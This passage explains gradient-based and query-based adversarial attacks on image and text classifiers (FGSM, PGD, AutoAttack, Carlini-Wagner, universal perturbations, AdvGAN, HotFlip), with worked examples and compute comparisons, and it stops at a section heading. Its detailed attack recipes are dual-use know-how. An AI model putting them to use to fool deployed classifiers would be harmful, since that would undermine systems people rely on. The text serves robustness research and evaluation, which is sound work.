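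Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. This is some evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It fits the first-order formula better, since the estimated rise in the loss depends on the size of the gradient, and a linear function can have a small gradient.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also objects that iterative attacks work better than one-step attacks. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, extra steps would not help.

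Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. According to one well-known theory, networks rely on patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people, though *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not involve such patterns. The 2026 work on exponential misalignment proposes that the images a network confidently assigns to one class extend in nearly every direction of image space, about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. If so, any image would lie close to every class.

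Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also explain adversarial examples by many small effects adding up, but inside the network. They start from the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can then activate many features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal for another feature. In their small artificial networks, vulnerability to a one-step Euclidean attack generally rose with overlap. They could not vary the overlap directly in a full-sized network, so the causal evidence there is weaker.

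### Why a larger budget adds little

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues reported that FGSM raised a network's top-1 error rate on ImageNet from about 22% on clean images to 63–69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Most of the increase came at the smallest budget, and a budget sixteen times as large changed the error rate by at most six percentage points.

Their detailed results show the same pattern. The two rows come from networks with different amounts of training, so the trend within each row is more informative than the gap between them.

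| Error rate at budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One-step least-likely-class method | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The least-likely-class method got slightly weaker as the budget grew. This can happen because one-step sign methods always use the whole budget, even when a smaller change would be more damaging. The best possible attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

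Suppose that moving one pixel by t levels in the gradient's direction changes the loss by t − t²/8, in arbitrary units. The loss rises by 1.5 at 2 levels and by a maximum of 2 at 4 levels. At 8 levels it is back to its starting value, and at 16 levels it is 16 units below that value. FGSM uses only the slope at the clean image, which is the same for every step size, so it can't account for the loss falling after 4 levels.

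The t² term represents curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) writes out this second-order term for the Euclidean attack. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 multiplies the linear term by 8 but the curvature term by 64, so the approximation stops being useful when the step is long enough. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attributes FGSM's limited strength to a linear assumption that may fail when the change is large.

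This explains why larger budgets make so few failed attacks succeed. The 2014 plot shows wrong answers over a wide range of ε, which suggests that many attacks that succeed at a small ε still succeed at a larger one. Together, these effects would keep the error rate nearly flat as ε grows.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest perturbation budgets and that accuracy stayed at about that level up to 32/255. It fell to almost zero at 128/255 because the perturbation had by then destroyed the content of the image, and people couldn't recognise it either.

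*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives a condition that shows what a single step misses. For a max-norm budget, the best change δ* has to satisfy

δ* = ε · sign(∇L(x + δ*, y))

The signs must come from the gradient at the altered image. FGSM takes them from the gradient at the clean image, so it is guaranteed to meet this condition only if the two gradients have the same signs.

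## Attacks that repeat the gradient step

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can correct directions that FGSM gets wrong. The two standard examples are the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD).

### The basic iterative method

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method as a direct extension of FGSM. It starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats one update:

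xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, which takes one gradient evaluation.
2. Move every pixel value by α, up or down, according to the sign of its slope.
3. Clip the result, which means moving any value outside the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value.

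The limits always refer to the original image, so the total change can't exceed the budget however many steps the attack takes.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level, so pixel values stayed whole numbers at every step. They chose the number of steps with the formula min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), where ε is in levels. This gives 5 steps at a budget of 4, 10 at 8, 20 at 16 and 36 at 32. The formula is a rule of thumb meant to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At a budget of 16, a value that always moves the same way reaches its limit after 16 steps. With the other four steps, a value can step back twice and still finish at the limit.

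*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* instead sets the step size α to ε/T, the budget divided by the number of steps. The attack then can't exceed the budget even without clipping, but a value reaches its limit only if all T steps move it in the same direction.

The method has several names, including BIM, I-FGSM and iterative gradient sign, and its definition varies slightly. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM without the clip and PGD as the clipped version with a random start.

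### A worked example

Suppose the loss depends on two pixel values, L = x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₂². The attack starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and can move each value by at most 1 in either direction. The gradient is (1, 2 − 6x₂). Raising x₁ always raises the loss, while raising x₂ raises it only until x₂ reaches 1/3. The maximum is therefore at (1, 1/3), where the loss is 1.33.

The gradient at the start is (1, 2), so FGSM raises both values by 1. At the resulting point, (1, 1), the loss is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, which is no higher than at the start. The iterative method with steps of 0.25 does much better.

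| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.06 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (1, 0.25) | 1.31 |
| 6 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |

The fifth step would take x₁ to 1.25, and the clip returns it to 1. From the fourth step on, x₂ alternates between 0.5 and 0.25 and can't settle at 1/3, because every move is 0.25 long. Further steps of this size don't raise the best loss, and the sixth lowers the loss, so it makes sense to keep the best image found instead of the last one. With steps of 0.125, x₂ would alternate between 0.25 and 0.375, and the best loss would rise to 1.328.

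Real attacks run into the same problem. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when PGD fails to fool a model, it often cycles on the boundary of the budget, commonly between two images. An attacker who detects the cycle can stop early. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. The similarity would be 1 if every sign stayed the same and 0 if half of them flipped, so 0.7 means that about 15% flipped at each step.

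### Targets, random starts and restarts

The iterative least-likely-class method uses the same loop but, like its one-step version, lowers the loss for the class with the lowest probability, y_LL:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y_LL)))

The attacker targets the class the model rates least likely for the clean image and keeps that target throughout, even if another class becomes less likely along the way. Kurakin and colleagues used the same step size and number of steps as for the basic method. Since the least likely class usually has little in common with the correct one, a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an airplane.

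Mądry and colleagues described the repeated sign step as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm in optimisation. "Projected" refers to the clip, since projecting a point means moving it to the nearest allowed one. Under a Euclidean budget, projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is too long. The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

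Their version starts at a random point within the budget. A restart repeats the whole attack from another random point, and the attacker succeeds if any run fools the model. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they took steps of 2/255, using 7 steps to train the network and 20 to test it. Seven steps can move a pixel value by at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so about one value in eight starts too far away to reach the limit it should move towards. Twenty steps are enough for all of them.

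Restarts can make an attack more successful even when a single run is fairly long. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy after one run of 100 steps and 89.3% after 20 such runs, so about 2.5% of the test images withstood one run but not all 20.

### Momentum

The basic method uses only the latest gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* adds a running total of past gradients, g, and takes the sign of that total:

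gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y)/‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The momentum method divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its components. Gradient size varies from step to step, and without this division, steps with large gradients could dominate the total. The decay factor μ determines how quickly old gradients lose influence. With μ = 0, the method reduces to the basic iterative method.

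Momentum is meant to keep the direction steady and carry the attack past poor local maxima, where every small move lowers the loss even though higher values exist elsewhere. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that momentum prevents strongly oscillating updates.

Momentum doesn't help in the worked example. With μ = 1 and steps of 0.25, both entries of g equal 1 after two steps. The gradient for x₂ has turned negative by then, but its total in g is still positive, so the third step raises x₂ to 0.75 and the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.56. Four steps end at (1, 0.5), as before, but over ten steps x₂ swings between 0 and 0.75. Momentum helps when small bumps in the loss make successive gradients disagree, but here they disagree because the steps are too long, and momentum makes the overshoot worse.

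Momentum made almost no difference to white-box success on normally trained ImageNet networks. The attack fooled Inception v3 every time with and without momentum, and on three other networks the two success rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Momentum did make the examples transfer better to other models, which helped the method win both the targeted and the untargeted attack tracks of the 2017 competition.

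### Adaptive step sizes and AutoAttack

Shorter steps reduce the overshoot but take longer to cross the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed changing the step size during the attack. They objected that standard PGD ignores both the number of steps available and whether the loss is still rising. In their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, the user sets only the number of steps:

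- The first step size is 2ε, long enough to take any value from one limit to the other. From a clean image, the first step gives exactly the FGSM image.
- APGD reviews its progress at checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
- It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then, unless it already halved the step at the previous checkpoint.
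- After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.
- Every update combines the new step, with weight 0.75, and the previous move, with weight 0.25.

The worked example shows why halving the step helps. A step of 0.125 from the best point in the table, (1, 0.25), leads to (1, 0.375) and a loss of 1.328. Halving the step again leads to (1, 0.3125) and a loss of 1.332, very close to the maximum.

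If a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move any pixel whose gradient is zero, whatever the step size. A defender could cause this by multiplying the scores that enter the softmax by a large constant, which changes none of the predicted labels and makes the model no more robust.

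Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that such scaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores that enter the softmax. The DLR loss takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. Because of the division, a constant that multiplies every score cancels out. On one defended CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 41.2% with a targeted form of the DLR loss.

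AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change, also run against nine classes
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models whose outputs involve no randomness. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. That model's original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

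### Searching for the smallest change

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, unlike PGD, search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so the perturbation size varies from image to image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a two-class linear model with score f(x) and weights w. The shortest way to the boundary between the classes is a straight line at right angles to it:

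r = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂²

The three-pixel cat-and-dog model had weights (2, −3, 1) and a score of 0.4 for the cat image. The formula gives r = (−0.057, 0.086, −0.029), with a Euclidean length of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the FGSM change that fooled the same model. Adding r brings the score to exactly 0, so DeepFool multiplies r by 1.02 to cross the boundary.

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to where that approximation places the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest one. This requires the gradient of every class's score, so one iteration on a ten-class model takes ten backward passes. In the experiments, fewer than three iterations were usually enough. Because the method is greedy, it may miss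 the smallest change to the image that would change the label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's changes were about five times as large as DeepFool's. Their comparison favoured DeepFool because they measured Euclidean length, while FGSM is designed for a max-norm budget. They also gave FGSM one budget for all images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop as soon as each image crossed the decision boundary. When they used the max-norm instead, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large.

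The attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises a weighted sum, like the L-BFGS attack of 2013, but with a different loss:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other score − target's score, −κ)

The scores are again those that enter the softmax. The second term falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest other score, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, moving past the boundary doesn't lower this term any further, so the optimiser can improve the result only by shrinking the change. The attack also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w. This keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping, so the attacker can use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

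The result depends on the constant c. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible loss functions, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps with each, which took 200,000 gradient evaluations per image. Cross-entropy performed worst. Its average gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the closest adversarial example than at the clean image, so no single value of c suited the whole path. FGSM and PGD largely avoid this problem because they use only the gradient's sign, so they fail only when the gradient rounds to zero.

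The extra computation produced much smaller changes, measured by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91.

### Whether PGD can stand in for all gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that it can represent every attack that relies on gradients. If so, a defender who had withstood PGD would not need to test the others. They based the argument on four observations about networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

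1. From random starting points, the loss rises steadily and levels off after a few steps.
2. Different starts end at similar losses. For each of five images, 100,000 restarts produced a narrow range of final losses with no extreme outliers.
3. The runs end in different places. The final points are about as far apart as random points within the budget, so the restarts aren't all finding the same maximum.
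4. Both normally trained and PGD-trained networks show this pattern, although the losses are much lower after PGD training.

They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much better maxima. They accept that isolated higher maxima may exist but argue that these would be hard to find, much as cryptographers consider a cipher secure if breaking it would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

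Earlier results by Carlini and Wagner give the conjecture some support. Their max-norm attack was about ten times slower than the basic iterative method, but it needed a smaller average change on CIFAR-10, 0.013 compared with 0.014 for the iterative method. The gap was larger on ImageNet, at 0.006 compared with 0.01.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) also found that the average loss levelled off before the last step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally and the other two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Croce and Hein saw the same pattern on the networks from 2017, but they interpret it differently. APGD reached higher losses than fixed-step PGD on those networks, so the fixed-step attacks had levelled off below the best available value. The loss in the worked example also stops improving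 below its maximum, at 1.31 rather than 1.33.

Similar losses after many restarts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and each contributes 2x − 3x² to the loss, like x₂ in the worked example. The highest possible loss is 1,024. PGD with steps of 0.25 leaves each value at some distance from 1/3, and over thousands of values the total shortfall varies little between restarts. Because every restart uses the same step size, final losses would cluster around 832 with a standard deviation of about 3, and none of 100,000 restarts would come close to 1,024. Halving the step size would raise the typical loss to 976.

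How much this matters depends on the model. Croce and Hein tested three step sizes, each with 100 steps, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the accuracy left on three CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255: the PGD-trained network from 2017 and two defences published in 2019, one by Mustafa and colleagues and one by Zhang and Wang.

| Model | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
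|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained network | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 36.6% |

On the PGD-trained network, the best fixed step came within one percentage point of AutoAttack, so the conjecture works well there. On the other two models, the choice of step size alone changed the result by 10 to 13 points, and the longest step beat APGD on both. Croce and Hein suggest that some defences distort the loss so badly that very long steps, which act like an informed random search, work better than climbing the loss in careful steps.

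The choice of loss mattered even more for Zhang and Wang's defence. APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 37.3%, far lower than cross-entropy did at any step size. APGD is also gradient-based, so PGD with cross-entropy can't represent all gradient-based attacks. The conjecture remains plausible only for attacks that maximise the same loss on models with a reasonably smooth loss surface.

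Doldo and colleagues argue for fixed-step PGD, reporting that APGD often does no better and that on ImageNet fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the attack ensemble used by RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models. Croce and Hein found that, with cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six fixed-step versions they tried on 32 of 43 models. These findings are compatible because APGD's advantage was small. It left 54.0% accuracy on average, compared with 54.8% for the most successful fixed-step version. A fixed step is usually adequate, but the table shows that it can fail badly on an unfamiliar defence.

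Durgule also warns that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, but the comparison behind this warning doesn't support it because it uses two different attack budgets. The two adversarially trained networks had final average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 under attacks with a budget of 0.1, and accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% under attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, about as close as the losses.

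Durgule's gradient measurements are more informative. Early in the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in one adversarially trained network and 0.20 in the other, yet both loss curves levelled off in much the same way. A plateau is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the loss around it. The study can't settle the conjecture, because Durgule used a single start for each loss curve and did not run AutoAttack.

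The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients, which Mądry and colleagues expected to be weaker. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of their MNIST network to 88.6%, while the three gradient-based parts left it between 90.6% and 93.7%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four parts on eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, and tied for strongest on the ninth.

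## Methods that are hard to count as one-step or iterative

FGSM and PGD are easy to classify because they start from scratch on every image and use gradients. Some other attacks do most of their computation before the attacker chooses an image, and some never compute a gradient. Whether these are one-step or iterative depends on which operations are counted as steps.

### Universal perturbations

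A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model when an attacker adds it to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such changes for ImageNet networks with this procedure:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the model's label changes, go on to another image.
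3. If the label stays the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter it, and add that change to v.
4. Trim v to the budget and continue, going through the set several times if necessary, until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

They used 10,000 images and a max-norm budget of 10/255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. These figures also count images that the model first got wrong and then got right, so they are not error rates. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

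The classifier assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space, so that a shift in one direction moves many different images into them.

Building a universal perturbation takes a long series of gradient evaluations, each depending on earlier ones, but applying it takes only one addition per image and no access to the model. Yuan and colleagues class the method as iterative, which describes how an attacker builds the perturbation. Their advice to choose one-time attacks for real-time work concerns how an attacker uses it, and applying a ready-made universal perturbation is faster than running FGSM.

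### Generator networks

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to turn clean images into adversarial ones. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained theirs by passing its output to the target classifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The gradient ran back through the classifier and into the generator's weights. The loss had two parts:

- The first part was the distance between the original image and the generator's output, which kept the change small.
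- The second part was the distance between the classifier's probabilities and a desired list. This list put the target class first and kept the other classes in their original order.

Each ImageNet generator was trained for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, or 128,000 images in all. Each aimed at one target class, so covering all 1,000 classes this way would take 128 million training images, counting repeats. Success on 1,000 test images ranged from 0% to 92.1% across 20 generators. The generators that produced a whole new image all reached at least 56.6%. Those that produced only a perturbation to add to the image were less reliable, and both that aimed at "volcano" failed almost completely.

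The perturbation-only generators also learned to add nearly the same pattern to every image. This pattern was in effect a universal perturbation, although each use still required a pass through the generator.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. Their method, AdvGAN, trains the generator to lower

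L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The first term of the loss measures how far the target model's prediction is from the chosen wrong class. The second is lower when the discriminator mistakes altered images for real ones, and the third penalises changes whose Euclidean length exceeds a set limit. With a max-norm budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. Removing the discriminator's term reduced it to 91.1%, and a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's gave 86.2%.

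AdvGAN produced 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation attack. AdvGAN's figure excludes the time taken to train its generator. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), a later variant, also trains a generator first and then uses it to produce examples.

An attack can be strong even if it uses little computation per image. In a public challenge based on a PGD-trained MNIST network, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93% when its generator was trained directly against the network. This is close to the 89.3% that PGD reached on a similarly trained network using 2,000 gradient evaluations per image. When Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against a substitute model instead, accuracy was 92.76%. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense* mistakenly reports 92.76% as AdvGAN's success rate, when in fact the network misclassified only about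 7% of the images.

The survey's labels are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues mark adversarial transformation networks and AdvGAN as iterative but GAP++, another trained generator, as one-shot.

### Attacks that only query the model

Query attacks repeat an update many times but have no access to gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope for pixel value i from the model's outputs on two slightly different images:

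slope ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is a loss computed from the model's output probabilities, h is a small number, and eᵢ changes only pixel value i. If the loss is 0.512 after raising the value by 0.01 and 0.508 after lowering it by 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.2. ZOO can pick a few pixel values at random, estimate their slopes, update them, and then pick others, so it doesn't need the whole gradient before each update. Each update builds on the image left by the previous one, so ZOO is iterative in the ordinary sense even though it makes no backward passes.

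For the one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and doesn't estimate slopes. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces its parent if it fools the model better. This search found a successful one-pixel change for 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet test images.

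According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search starts from 400 candidates. Each round tests one new version of each candidate, which takes 400 queries. The attacker can send all 400 at once but must wait for the results before starting the next round. Ten rounds therefore take about 4,000 queries in ten sequential stages, with no gradient computations.

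### Random restarts

An attacker can also run a one-step attack, such as R+FGSM, from many random starting points and keep the best result. Twenty restarts require 20 gradient evaluations, as many as a 20-step PGD attack. But the restarts are independent, so an attacker with enough hardware can run all 20 at the same time.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example where each of 3,072 values adds 2x − 3x² to the loss, 20 PGD steps of 0.25 end at a loss near 832. A single step from a random start does best on average when its size is about 0.56, which gives a loss of about −230. The best of 20 such restarts would typically reach about −180. A single step moves every value by the same distance, but the values start at different distances from their best position. Later steps can correct the resulting errors, while further restarts only produce new random distances.

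### Word and character swaps

Text doesn't allow small steps, because it is made of discrete characters and words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) nevertheless uses gradients to attack a classifier that reads text one character at a time. *OutFlip* (2021) describes the same method for whole words.

The model represents each word as a list with one entry for every word in its vocabulary, with a 1 for the word present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the slope for b minus the slope for a.

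One backward pass gives these slopes for every vocabulary word at every position. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the attacker can use that one pass to rank 199,980 possible swaps. If the slopes are 0.2 for "good", 0.5 for "fine" and 1.4 for "decent", replacing "good" with "decent" has an estimated effect of 1.2, while replacing it with "fine" has an estimated effect of 0.3. The attacker can limit the choice to words with similar meanings and the same part of speech.

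Making only the highest-ranked swap is a one-step attack, though the linear estimate may be poor because a swap is a large jump. HotFlip can also use beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions at each stage, to find multiple changes that work well together, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020). If the attacker recomputes the gradient after each swap, the attack is iterative.

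### Preparation cost and cost per use

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, record two measures of the computation an attack needs, so they don't have to choose one label. Their survey covers attacks on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by reward to choose a series of actions. An attacker may alter what the agent observes at thousands of successive moments, so the computation needed for each use matters.

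They write each cost as three numbers: steps, forward passes per step, and backward passes per step. In preparation, the steps set up or train the attack. In use, the steps are the T moments at which the attacker alters an observation, which correspond to T images in an attack on a classifier. Where a number varies, they write + for a method that iterates, ++ for a slower one, and +++ for one that trains an additional model.

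The first five rows of the table follow their classification, and the last two apply the same notation to restarts and HotFlip.

| Method | Preparation | Use on T inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0, 0, 0) | (T, 1, 1) |
| PGD | (0, 0, 0) | (T, +, +) |
| Query attacks, such as ZOO and the one-pixel attack | (0, 0, 0) | (T, ++, 0) |
| Generators, such as adversarial transformation networks and AdvGAN | (+++, 2, 2) | (T, 1, 0) |
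| Universal perturbations | (++, 1, 1) | (T, 0, 0) |
| One-step attack with 20 random starts | (0, 0, 0) | (T, 20, 20) |
| HotFlip with r successive swaps | (0, 0, 0) | (T, r, r) |

The generator row has two passes of each kind during training because the computation runs through both the generator and the target model.

Schott and colleagues also combine the entries into a total by multiplying the number of steps by the compute used for the passes in each step, then adding preparation and use. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a gradient evaluation takes about as much as three forward passes. By this estimate, a generator as large as the target model takes about a third as long per image as FGSM, and it would remain faster until one pass through it took three times as much compute as one through the target.

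Each query counts as one forward pass in the total. This is reasonable for measuring computation, but the owner of a remote system may charge for queries, limit them or notice an unusual number of them.

### A break-even example

Suppose that preparing a universal perturbation takes 100,000 gradient evaluations, enough for one pass over 10,000 images at ten evaluations each. A 20-step attack on each image reaches the same total after 100,000/20 = 5,000 images. If both methods succeed equally often, the universal perturbation is more efficient beyond that point. For 50,000 images, it still takes 100,000 evaluations, while the 20-step attack takes a million. FGSM, which needs one evaluation per image, reaches 100,000 evaluations after 100,000 images.

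Schott and colleagues expect universal perturbations to be less effective because they don't adapt to each input. Suppose the universal perturbation fools the model on 80% of images and the 20-step iterative attack fools it on all of them. For N images, the universal perturbation takes 100,000/(0.8N) evaluations per success, compared with 20 for the iterative attack. The break-even point rises to 6,250 images, or to 10,000 if the universal perturbation succeeds on only 50%.

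An attacker who needs every image to succeed could try the universal perturbation first and run the 20-step attack only on the failures. At 80% success this saves 16 evaluations per image on average, so the break-even point is again 6,250 images, or slightly more if the attacker has to run a forward pass on each image to find the failures. If the attacker has no access to gradients by then, it can't run the 20-step attack on the remaining 20% of images.

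If one of Baluja and Fischer's generators takes as much computation to run as the target model, training it on 128,000 images takes the equivalent of about 256,000 gradient evaluations, and each use takes a third of an evaluation. If both attacks succeed equally often, the generator uses less total computation than a 20-step attack after about 13,000 images, but only for one target class.

These calculations assume that the target model stays the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images with universal perturbations added, then computed a new perturbation against it. The new perturbation changed the network's labels for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the extra training. An attacker whose target is retrained this way has to repeat the computation and succeeds less often. Printed patches likewise require computation up front and can then be reused.

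### What to count

Even when preparation is counted separately from use, an attack's cost may not show whether it is one-step or iterative. In Schott and colleagues' notation, a one-step attack with 20 random starts and a 20-step PGD attack have the same cost, (T, 20, 20), although only PGD builds on its earlier gradients.

All these cases can be classified by counting the gradient evaluations on one input that must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. An attack is one-step if it has one such evaluation and iterative if it has two or more. The computation used in preparation should be reported separately.

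By this definition, FGSM with 20 random starts is a one-step attack that uses 20 gradient evaluations, and 20 PGD runs of 100 steps each are a 100-step attack that uses 2,000. DeepFool takes one step per iteration, because the backward passes within an iteration don't depend on each other. HotFlip takes one step for each swap that follows a new gradient.

Universal perturbations, generators and query attacks use no gradient evaluations per image, so they are neither one-step nor iterative. They differ in the other work they require. A full description of one of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators would include the single forward pass it needs per image and its preparation on 128,000 images for one target class. A full description of ZOO or the one-pixel attack would include the number of queries per image and the number of rounds that have to wait for earlier results.

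## What extra steps cost and what they gain

When an attacker has the model's weights and edits the image file directly, the computation a gradient attack needs is easy to calculate. The number of gradient evaluations is the number of images times the steps per run times the runs per image.

| Attack on 10,000 images | Steps per run | Runs per image | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
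| 20-step iterative attack | 20 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 50-step PGD with 10 restarts | 50 | 10 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000-step PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 |

Checking for success during the run adds little, because the forward pass at each step already shows whether the previous step changed the label.

Doldo and colleagues note that guidelines for testing defences have long recommended attacks of 1,000 steps or more. They equate the computation for one such test on ImageNet with 100 epochs of training, or 100 passes through the training images. That figure is too high for the 50,000 validation images they used, because a 1,000-step attack on those takes at most 50 million gradient evaluations, equivalent to about 39 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

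Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that 20 to 100 steps take 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image once. They assume that a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much, the range is 60 to 300 times.

### When running time departs from the count

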